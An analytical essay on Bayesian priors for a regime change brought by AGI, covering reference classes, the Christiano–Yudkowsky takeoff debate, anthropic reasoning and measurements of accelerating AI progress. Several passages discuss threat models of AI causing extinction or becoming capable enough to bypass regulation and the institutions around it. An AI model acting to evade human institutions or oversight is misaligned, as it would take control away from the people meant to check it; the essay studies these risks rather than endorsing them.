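- Mathematicians solve notable open conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year. The data here are the best of the four and the resemblance to AGI is the weakest.

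He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The third argument again depends on how time is measured. Two events in 10,000 calendar years would give a chance of 1/5,000 a year, and weighting the years by technological progress raises the upper limit to 1/130.

Davidson's results also depend on what counts as a trial. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year is a trial, 8% if the trials are percentage increases in the total work AI researchers have done, and 15% if they are percentage increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Both inputs were growing fast, so many trials fit into a few years. The 15% figure is also higher because, for computing power, he gives half the weight to a later starting date, when the computation needed to run a human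 brain first became affordable.

Extending his calendar version to 2100, and counting the years up to 2025 as failures, gives a 17% probability of AGI if the first-trial probability is 1/300. The lowest and highest first-trial probabilities in his range give 7% and 31%. His overall estimate for 2100, which combines the clocks and allows for the possibility that AGI is unachievable, is 20%. He points out that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. In his framework, a probability much below 5% for 2036 requires having expected in 1956 that AGI would take centuries.

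| Record and clock | Count | Break or arrival within 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth modes, by calendar year (Hanson) | 2 in 10,000 years | 1.5% |
| Large, robust jumps in one technology trend (AI Impacts) | 0.001 a year | 7% |
| AGI, by calendar year (Davidson) | 0 in 70 years, first-trial probability 1/300 | 17% |
| Growth modes, by doubling (Hanson) | 2 in 25.7 doublings | 23–33% |
| Steps in productivity growth (Philippon) | 3 in 373 years | 45% |

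The rows describe different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. AGI could arrive without starting a new regime, and something short of AGI could start one. For AI, the most relevant rows are probably Davidson's and the count of growth modes by doubling. They give a prior probability of a break between 5% and 35%, before using any evidence about how AI has progressed.

### Arguments for a low break prior

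Optimists often cite predicted upheavals that never came, as Miron and Landau-Taylor do. This is real evidence about the hazard, because if people have announced a new era many times and none has begun, such announcements deserve little weight. But some famous failed predictions, like several of Miron's examples, were forecasts that a trend would continue. Von Foerster's curve failed because population growth slowed, which ended the regime it was based on. Paul Ehrlich and Lester Brown predicted in the 1970s that world population would pass 7 billion by 2000 if the world avoided famine. It reached only 6 billion, as the magazine Reason recounts, because growth slowed more than they expected. An optimist can fairly answer that this slowdown harmed nobody, but an optimist who says so is talking about the post-break rate and has accepted that regimes end.

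Christiano has a more theoretical argument for gradual change. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has nearly as large an effect. People will be trying hard to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow without a sudden leap.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, attacked this argument line by line in an exchange with Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His best counterexample is a nuclear pile. The chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average but keeps growing if each produces 1.001, so a tiny change can make a safe pile dangerous. AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold. Christiano replied that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, not thousands of times faster. It might double the pace of AI research, then double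 it again within six months, then within three. He accepted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

Even if Christiano is right about all of this, he has not given a reason for a low prior probability of a break. An economy that doubles in four years is growing by 19% a year, about six times the present rate, and forecasts based on past growth would be badly wrong. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on his argument, points out that his continuous takeoff is still much faster than in any mainstream view. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect the present regime to end, but they disagree about how abruptly.

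Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as normal technology supports a low prior more directly. If the limits on deployment lie outside AI systems, better AI will still run into them, as electricity and computers did. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep world output close to its trend until an AI becomes capable enough to bypass them, at which point he expects the world to end abruptly. Slow deployment before then therefore isn't evidence for one view over the other. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that no technology has yet bypassed the institutions around it, so the burden of proof lies with those who expect one to. That is a good reason to start with a low prior, but a weaker one than it seems, because earlier technologies could not act without people to operate them.

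### Arguments for a high break prior

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. A fairly small change in design let humans master fields such as nuclear physics that natural selection had not prepared them for. He infers that AI developers could come across a similar change.

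Christiano's objection is that evolution was not trying to produce animals that were good at science or engineering, so it had no reason to approach that ability gradually. AI developers do want useful systems, and they should pick up any cheap improvement early. He adds a Bayesian point that deserves spelling out. Let q be the probability that his explanation is correct, assuming that intelligence is not especially prone to leaps. If his explanation fully predicts the human leap, then the leap had a probability of at least q even on that assumption. The Bayes factor in favour of leap-prone intelligence is therefore at most

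$$\frac{1}{q}$$

The whole history of human evolution can at most double the odds if q is 50%, but it could multiply them by 20 if q is 5%. Yudkowsky in effect replies that q is small, because theories devised to explain away the few contrary cases often deserve a low prior probability. Neither put a number on q in this part of the exchange, although much of their disagreement depends on it. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* offers a more practical approach. Evolution evidently did find simple changes that made a great difference, so the question is whether AI developers would overlook such changes for as long as evolution did.

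Pessimists also appeal to what happened when more intelligent species arrived, as the concerned group did in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. As a record of breaks, this history supports a very low hazard, because a species capable of running an industrial economy has appeared only once in the roughly 550 million years that animals have been common. The many extinctions that followed count as one case, since the same species was involved in all of them.

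The argument works better as a claim about what follows if a superior intelligence arrives. The break prior for AI is then the probability of arrival multiplied by the probability that arrival starts a new regime (plus a little for breaks that need no AGI). If the probability of AGI by 2100 is 17%, someone who finds the species argument convincing and puts the second probability at 90% gets a break prior of about 15%, while someone who puts it at 10% gets about 2%. Many pessimists would give a figure above 15%, but to go much higher they need evidence that AGI is close, which Davidson deliberately left out of his prior.

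### Whether any reference class fits

All of these estimates compare AI with a *reference class*, a set of past cases that supposedly resemble it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison for existential risk. They argue that we can't learn anything about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it from the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution or past industrial accidents. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and scientists can extrapolate from many small asteroid impacts to rare large ones because physics connects the two.

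They add that a forecaster's track record can't fill the gap. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probabilities, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. In practice, then, scoring wouldn't reveal that a forecaster systematically exaggerates very small risks.

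Freitas-Groff (2023) tried different ways of choosing and combining reference classes, and got priors for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of today's human resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. The second range is proportionally much narrower, perhaps because control over resources is close to what a break would mean, while extinction also depends on how dangerous the world is after the break, and history offers even less guidance about that.

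Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than people on both sides tend to remember. They say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". They object to governments using estimates of AI risk to justify costly restrictions, arguing that a state owes people reasons they could accept before it limits their freedom. They don't object to forecasting as research or to forecasts of AI milestones.

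The usual reply is that any decision about a precaution implies a probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs C and would on average prevent a loss of L if a break came. It is worth taking when the probability of a break is greater than C/L. A government that turns down a precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 is acting as though the probability were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor face a version of this problem. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, and a reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

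Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to choose policies that help across the whole range of estimates, including the negligible ones, but that works only for some decisions. If the threshold C/L is 1%, every row of the table above exceeds it, and the government can take the precaution without deciding which clock is right. If the threshold is 20%, the precaution is justified on the doubling clock but not on the calendar clock. The reply about implied numbers shows that the government will then be relying on one of the clocks whether or not it acts. It doesn't show that anyone has good enough grounds to impose that choice on people who disagree, and for expensive restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these records don't provide such grounds.

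## Checking how far the answer rests on the prior

Past breaks leave a wide range of defensible priors, from about 5% to 35% for a break within 75 years on the most relevant records. An analyst who picks one figure from that range and reports only the resulting probability hides how much the choice mattered. A simple check brings it out:

1. Calculate the probability of a break for every prior that informed people hold, not just the preferred one.
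2. Find the prior at which the decision would change.
3. Report both, along with the Bayes factor, so that readers can put in their own prior.

With a break prior of p, the first step is

$$P(B\mid D)=\frac{BF\times p}{BF\times p+(1-p)}$$

For the second, let d be the probability of a break at which the decision changes. The prior at which it flips, p*, satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{1}{BF}\times\frac{d}{1-d}$$

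The table uses a precaution worth taking if the probability of a break is above 20%.

| Bayes factor | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior at which the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 6.4 | 0.6% | 6% | 42% | 86% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 92% | 99% | 0.25% |

The middle row shows the record of ten events followed by 25, with the date of the break known in advance. Its flip point of 3.8% is below the whole range of priors, which runs from 5% to 35%. After seeing this record, people at the two ends of the range would put the probability of a break at 25% and 78%, but everyone in the range would take the precaution. If the date is unknown, the Bayes factor drops to 1.7 and the flip point rises to 13%. That is inside the range, so whether someone takes the precaution now depends on their prior.

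Statisticians call this way of working backwards from a conclusion *reverse-Bayes analysis*. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces it to I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception (ESP) in 1950. If someone guesses random digits from 0 to 9, and ESP would make every guess right, each correct guess multiplies the odds of ESP by ten. A sceptic who still thinks ESP less likely than not would have to defend prior odds below 1 in 1,000 after three correct guesses, and below 1 in 10²⁰ after twenty.

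Twenty correct guesses would make most people suspect a trick. If a successful trick had even a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, the guesses can't raise the odds of ESP by more than a factor of about a million, however many there are. Evidence about AI has the same kind of limit.

Held and colleagues report that some statisticians consider the method a form of cheating, because it lets people choose a prior to get the conclusion they want. The complaint would be fair if an analyst adopted the flip point as a belief, but comparing the flip point with independent reasons for a prior makes cheating harder.

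Bringing two people's probabilities close together takes much stronger evidence than changing one person's decision. The two machine owners had break priors of 1% and 50%, and the breakdown that both accepted as evidence widened the gap between them from 49 points to 82. Two people with those priors come within five points of each other only when the Bayes factor reaches about 1,900, which puts them at 95% and over 99.9%.

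Evidence against a break could bring them equally close with a Bayes factor of only about 19 in favour of continuity. But even the simulated record of 100 observations without a break gave a factor of just about 12.

### The priors inside the Bayes factor

The Bayes factors in the table depend on the prior for the post-break rate as well as on the data. Raising that prior's mean from 2.5 events a year to 100 lowered the Bayes factor for the ten-and-25 record from 11 to 0.74. A 10% prior probability of a break would rise to 55% in the first case and fall to 8% in the second. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves a similar result for the model it studies, in which changing only the scale of a prior can reverse which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours.

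Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, are less worried that the answer depends on the prior. They regard the prior on a parameter as part of the hypothesis, so changing it changes the question and should change the answer. The dependence is worrying when a modest change in the prior reverses the conclusion. Reporting guidelines for Bayesian work therefore regularly recommend plotting the Bayes factor over a range of modestly different priors. For complicated models this used to mean refitting the model for every point on the plot, but Bartoš and colleagues show how to get the whole curve from one extra fit.

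In a dispute about breaks, the sensible range is probably the post-break rates that supporters of the break hypothesis would accept as their own view. A break to two or three events a year is a different claim from a break to hundreds, and the same record can support one and count against the other.

### When a study reports only a p-value

Many studies that test for a break give no Bayes factor at all. They give a *p-value*, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing had changed. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, supply a rough conversion. For p below about 0.37, the Bayes factor in favour of a change is at most about

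$$\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}$$

A p-value of 0.05 can therefore multiply the odds of a break by at most about 2.5, a p-value of 0.01 by about 8, and a p-value of 0.001 by about 53. Someone who starts with a 10% prior probability of a break can reach at most 21% after a result with p = 0.05, which many journals would call significant.

The odds are this low because a p-value close to 0.05 is not very probable under the alternative either. Sellke and colleagues simulated a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Among the trials with a p-value of about 0.05, at least 23% involve a useless drug, and the share is typically close to half. The 23% figure corresponds to odds of a little over 3 to 1 that a drug works. These odds are slightly better than the formula allows because they are calculated for working drugs with whatever effect makes such a p-value most likely.

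The formula applies to precise hypotheses, such as that a rate has stayed exactly or very nearly the same. It also assumes a valid p-value. If the analyst searched for the best break date without correcting for the search, even 2.5 to 1 overstates the evidence for a break. Sellke and colleagues prefer a full Bayes factor whenever someone can specify the alternative.

### Past, recent and future breaks

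How much the break prior matters depends largely on when the break is supposed to have happened. The two middle rows of the next table use the likelihood ratio given by Hanks and colleagues. The calculation assumes that a rate known to be 1 event a year rose to 2.5 on a known date, and that 2.5 events a year have occurred since.

| Supposed break | Bayes factor | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 50% |
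|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1890, in the coal mines | 3.7 trillion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Ten years ago | 2,700 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Two years ago | 4.9 | 5% | 83% |
| Still to come | 1 | 1% | 50% |

Data can settle whether a break happened long ago. Berlind and colleagues reran one of their simulations with breaks inside the record, varying three settings of their prior between 0.1 and 0.00001. The results hardly changed. Even when the method had to estimate the number of breaks, its average error in that number changed by less than half a break.

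A recent break is harder to judge, because the data can shift opinion without settling it. Even if both rates are known, a person who starts with a 1% probability of a break needs almost six years of typical data to reach 50%. If the new rate is unknown, the wait also depends on how well the prior for that rate matches it. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) tests a method for detecting when a process goes wrong and when it recovers. When the prior for the bad periods was centred too low, the method was slower to detect both changes. When it was centred too high, the method was slower to detect that the process had gone wrong and missed a few bad periods altogether. People who expect a very large break may similarly be slow to recognise a moderate one.

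The record so far is equally probable whether or not a break is still to come, so it leaves the prior probability of that break unchanged. Koop and Potter note one exception, a prior that ties the future break to something the data reveal. The usual link is the hazard, the probability of a break in a given year, but it is weak. With one break in 200 years and a Beta(1, 99) prior on the hazard, the probability of another break within 75 years was 36%. Ten more years without a break would lower it to 35%.

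### Quiet years as evidence

Suppose someone believes that a new regime began four years ago, around the release of ChatGPT, and that it raised the risk of a global catastrophe from almost nothing to 1% a year. No such catastrophe has followed. With no events, the likelihood ratio given by Hanks and colleagues reduces to

$$e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)a}$$

where λ₀ and λ₁ are the old and new yearly rates and a is the number of years since the break. Four quiet years at 1% multiply the odds of the new regime by 0.96, so a person at 50% should move to 49%. Halving the odds would take 69 years. If the old risk was already 0.2% a year, which is Steinhardt's rate for events that kill a tenth of the population, halving them would take 87 years.

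A claim of 10% a year is much easier to test. Four quiet years multiply its odds by 0.67, and less than seven halve them. The lack of a disaster since ChatGPT is therefore a reasonable argument against a pessimist who claimed 10% a year, but almost no argument against one who claimed 1%. Even the 20% risk by 2100 that Rosenberg and colleagues found among the concerned group is only about 0.3% a year if spread evenly, and four quiet years multiply the odds of such a regime by 0.99.

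Quiet years are also evidence about how dangerous the new regime is. Suppose a pessimist thinks the new risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year if there has been a break. After four quiet years, the probability of the higher figure falls from 50% to 41%, and the average risk falls from 5.5% to 4.7% a year. The pessimist should become somewhat less alarmed while remaining nearly as confident that the regime has changed.

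Some authors deny that survival is any evidence of safety when the event would have left nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, imagine a period in which a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors contains an eruption. Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from these histories would get about 9%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the chance of surviving the event falls. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve "no confidence" for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

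In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom start from the same worry and look for evidence that avoids it. They use data on when planets form to calculate when intelligent species would tend to appear under different rates of cosmic catastrophe, then compare the results with when we appeared. They find that a habitable planet suffers at most about one sterilising event per billion years. The method assumes a steady hazard over cosmic history, so it can't rule out a danger that people created a few years ago.

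In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) disagrees with the underlying worry. Thomas accepts that survivors who know the chance of an eruption is 50% should expect few eruptions in their past, but it doesn't follow that survivors who find few eruptions should infer a 50% chance. Surviving for many generations is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that this cancels out the tendency of survivors to see few eruptions. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is therefore a good estimate of the chance of an eruption.

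To support this, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can treat the record like a series of coin flips. An Earthling with the same record knows everything relevant that she knows. The only difference is which of the two he is, and that seems to have no bearing on volcanoes.

Believers in the anthropic shadow can compare survivors to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. If she catches only large fish, she has learned nothing about the small ones. Thomas answers that the size of a net's holes usually has nothing to do with which fish live in the pond, whereas a species' survival depends directly on how often it faces disaster. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond held no small fish.

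Thomas concedes that one step is controversial, because some views about how to reason from one's own existence make the total number of people relevant even to ordinary coin flips. He denies that everyday reasoning about chance should depend on such views. That seems right to me as common sense, but it isn't a proof.

For AI, the dispute makes little practical difference at present. If the new regime carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, one side gives four quiet years a Bayes factor of 0.96 and the other gives them 1. The dispute also concerns only events that leave no observers. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence.

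### Whether more evidence must bring agreement

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different priors watch the same data indefinitely, each can be certain in advance that their forecasts of the whole future will become as close as they like. The main condition is that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible.

The condition excludes anyone who gives a break a probability of exactly zero, since no Bayes factor can change a prior of zero. It also excludes a less obvious case, in which breaks keep recurring and one person is certain that the hazard is 1/50 a year while another is certain that it is 1/1,000. Each rules out the long-run frequency of breaks that the other expects, so the theorem doesn't apply. If they both give the hazard a Beta prior instead, they can learn it from the data and their forecasts will converge.

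The theorem does not limit how long agreement can take, though. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. The sceptic initially puts the chance of heads at 11% and the optimist at 89%, while the true chance is 65%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but they still differ by 23 points on some statements about the long run. By QuantEcon's approximation, narrowing the second gap to five points would take about 14,000 flips. Anyone hoping for agreement about AI should therefore specify which forecasts they want people to agree on, because forecasts for next year can converge long before forecasts for the century.

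The theorem also covers only forecasts of what people will observe, and people who agree on those forecasts can still disagree about what the observations mean. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that tiny doubts about how to interpret the data can leave a large and permanent disagreement of this kind. In an AI version of their main example, an optimist and a pessimist give a break prior probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, and both follow a monthly measure of AI progress. If there has been a break, the optimist expects the measure to beat its old trend in very nearly 68% of months, and the pessimist expects very nearly 72%. If there has been no break, they expect 32% and 28%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the measure is uninformative and could beat the trend in any share of months over the long run.

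Suppose the observed frequency settles at 72% after a very long time. The pessimist becomes almost certain of a break. The optimist, who thought 72% virtually impossible for a working measure, concludes that this one is worthless and returns to a prior probability of one-third. At 68%, the optimist becomes almost certain of a break, while the pessimist concludes that the measure is worthless and returns to their own prior. At most other frequencies, both return to their priors. Their probabilities of a break always stay at least a third apart.

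At the outset, each was nearly sure of learning the truth and nearly sure that the other would not. They never agree on whether the frequency with which the measure beats its trend means there has been a break. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because they do come to agree perfectly on what that frequency will be in future.

This result depends on how the doubts are distributed. In their more general analysis, Acemoglu and colleagues find that disagreement lasts if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as under a power law, but not if it falls off exponentially. They also show that small doubts have little effect in the medium run, when opinions can stay close for a long time. In the example, telling 68% from 72% with any confidence would take several hundred months of data.

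On records as short as those for AI, large doubts about a measure are the more pressing problem, because they cap the Bayes factor. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 20% chance that some measure of progress is worthless, and that a worthless measure would show a dramatic rise half the time. The probability of seeing such a rise is then at least 10% without a break and at most 90% with one. The Bayes factor can't exceed 9, however dramatic the rise, so it can lift a 1% prior probability of a break to at most about 8%. Bringing people with priors of 1% and 50% within five points of each other requires a factor of 1,900. Four such measures could together exceed that, but only if the reasons for doubting each one were independent of the reasons for doubting the others.

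## A worked case: has AI progress changed pace?

We have far more data on what AI systems can do than on the harm they cause, so the pace of AI progress is a good test of these methods on real data. People who follow the field point to two possible breaks. Scores on capability tests seem to have started rising faster in 2024, around the time developers released the first *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In early 2026, OpenAI's models began to improve much faster at predicting text.

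### Four measures and eight curves

The most careful study of the first break is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It looked at four measures. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one score. The second is the *time horizon*, measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The other two are an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

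Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and five curves that sped up smoothly. The most extreme of these five reached infinity at a finite date.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI used *expanding-window cross-validation*. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the curve's error on the next six months of scores, then added one more observation and repeated. A curve that follows noise in the early data will predict the later data badly, so this method penalises needless complexity, as the Occam factor does. But it doesn't use a prior probability of a break, so it can rank the curves without giving the probability that a break occurred.

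On three of the four measures, the pair of separate lines did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI is confident that progress accelerated but can't give a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for a test that allows so few attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to have much chance of detecting a break. Progress sped up on the other three measures, which mostly test programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in these fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped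 up as much.

Epoch AI also publishes the ECI scores of individual models, which we can use to calculate a rough Bayes factor. Eighteen models set a new record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The table uses BIC to compare one straight line through these records with two separate lines, split at September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The last column applies the heavier penalty for a break date found by searching the data.

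| Records included | Points a year, before and after | Bayes factor, date known | Bayes factor, date searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 2.3 and 14.2 | 15 million | 800,000 |
| All except GPT-4 | 11.5 and 14.2 | 32 | 1.9 |

Removing GPT-4 from the series of record-setting models reduces the evidence for a break from overwhelming to moderate or negligible. Nothing beat GPT-4's score for almost a year, so it is the only point in the series that shows how slow progress was before 2024. Epoch AI's own comparison is more robust because it adds a 2022 score for GPT-3.5 and includes non-reasoning models released after September 2024, which improved by only about 6 points a year.

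The pace since September 2024 is much better established. The line through the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 predicts a score of about 166 for mid-September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This index showed no sign of a second break by then.

### Odds of four to one against a bend

METR's time horizons show a similar change. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six models to support this. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate for recent models of a doubling about every three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year.

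In an online discussion of this trend, one analyst fitted both a straight line and a two-piece line to the logarithm of the time horizon. The two-piece line had the better BIC. The analyst then repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the AI models, and concluded that the two-piece line still clearly fitted better. A critic objected that using BIC meant assuming a prior without stating it. They proposed starting with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and updating them with the ratio of the marginal likelihoods.

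Suppose the two-piece line's BIC is lower by 6. The Bayes factor is then about

$$e^{6/2}\approx 20$$

The critic's prior odds of a bend are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%. Someone who began with even odds would reach 95%, and someone who began at 50 to 1 against a bend would reach only 29%.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, because BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor and the critic wanted to combine it with the prior. If the BIC difference had been 6, the critic would also have believed in the bend.

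This result is more fragile if the analyst forgot to count the date of the bend as a parameter. With 16 models in the record, counting it would divide the Bayes factor by four and lower the critic's probability to 56%. The ordinary BIC penalty is enough for this date because the two pieces meet at the bend and the fit changes smoothly as the bend moves.

Another reader predicted that the date of the bend would be unstable, so the analyst collected the dates from all the reduced data sets. Half fell between February and May 2024, and 95% were earlier than mid-May. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. Some readers took the earlier dates as evidence that reasoning models had not caused the bend, since several models without written reasoning already lay on the faster trend. They raised the possibility that developers had begun training models on checkable answers before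 releasing models that reasoned at length.

The early date is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A two-piece line can't jump, so if scores did jump in September, the line would have to bend earlier to reach the higher level in time. In the ECI records, the two lines in the first row of the table are about 8 points apart in September 2024, and the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one in January. An analyst who assumed a bend with no jump could therefore date the change about eight months too early.

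### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The evidence for the second break comes from *pretraining loss*. Developers train a model to predict text before they train it to answer questions or solve problems. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to measure how well it predicts. We take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then average these values. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

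Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that AI developers use the measure in shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and her colleagues fitted a two-piece line that bends in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. They left another OpenAI model, which was unreleased, out of the fit.

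A fall of 0.022 raises the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. Between February and November 2026, the fitted line falls by about 0.12, more than it fell from 2022 to the bend.

This is a large change, but the record after it covers only nine months. Mowshowitz discusses two possible measurement problems in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little text for the test. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and the figures may not correct for that. This could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and later models, but would not easily explain a bend two years afterwards.

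Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against the amount of computation used in training. That would be a useful check because, as with Hanson's growth modes, whether a break appears could depend on what is on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI suddenly increased its training computation in 2026, loss could follow a steady trend when plotted against computation and still show a break when plotted by calendar year.

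gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power that had been waiting for a successful method. The rapid fall in loss would then be a backlog clearing. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

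The numbers are compatible with gw's account. The fitted loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year since 2022. At that rate, the fall since February equals about two and a half years of progress. The comparison is slightly circular, because the average includes the fast months, but it shows that a long delay followed by a rapid recovery could produce a curve of about this shape. If a backlog and a lasting change of pace would produce much the same losses up to November, which explanation someone prefers will depend mostly on how often they think AI companies suffer delays and how often the pace of research changes permanently.

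### A change in loss without a change in scores

The two breaks don't appear in the same data. Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while the models' test scores rose a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The gain came largely from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, while ECI stayed on the trend it had followed since 2024.

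This is less contradictory than it sounds, because loss measures only one source of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast ECI scores rise among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss. Using models that anyone can download, he found that scores rose 52% as fast as those of the leading models of this type (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models are similar, which Ivanov says is uncertain, about half of their progress would not appear in a loss curve.

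Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's loss curve. That curve also falls over time, but it would be expected to fall even without a break, so a second company's curve supports a break only if it becomes steeper. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

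According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested another possible reason why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while ECI and METR's own capability index, MCI, do not. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a difficult task a model may write thousands of tokens, and some models make better use of them than others. METR offers this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed its note less thoroughly than its usual research reports.

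### One speed-up at each company

Anthropic's models may have had a separate break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of ECI and found that the models' capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate.

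*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a personal comment on that assessment, reports METR's view that AI systems doing AI research are probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. This explanation implies that AI has greatly increased the researchers' effective labour. Progress comes from computing power as well as algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, effective labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Allowing for discoveries that get harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

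METR's reasons for crediting AI are not public, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. An outsider's trust in METR's judgement therefore roughly limits how large their Bayes factor can be.

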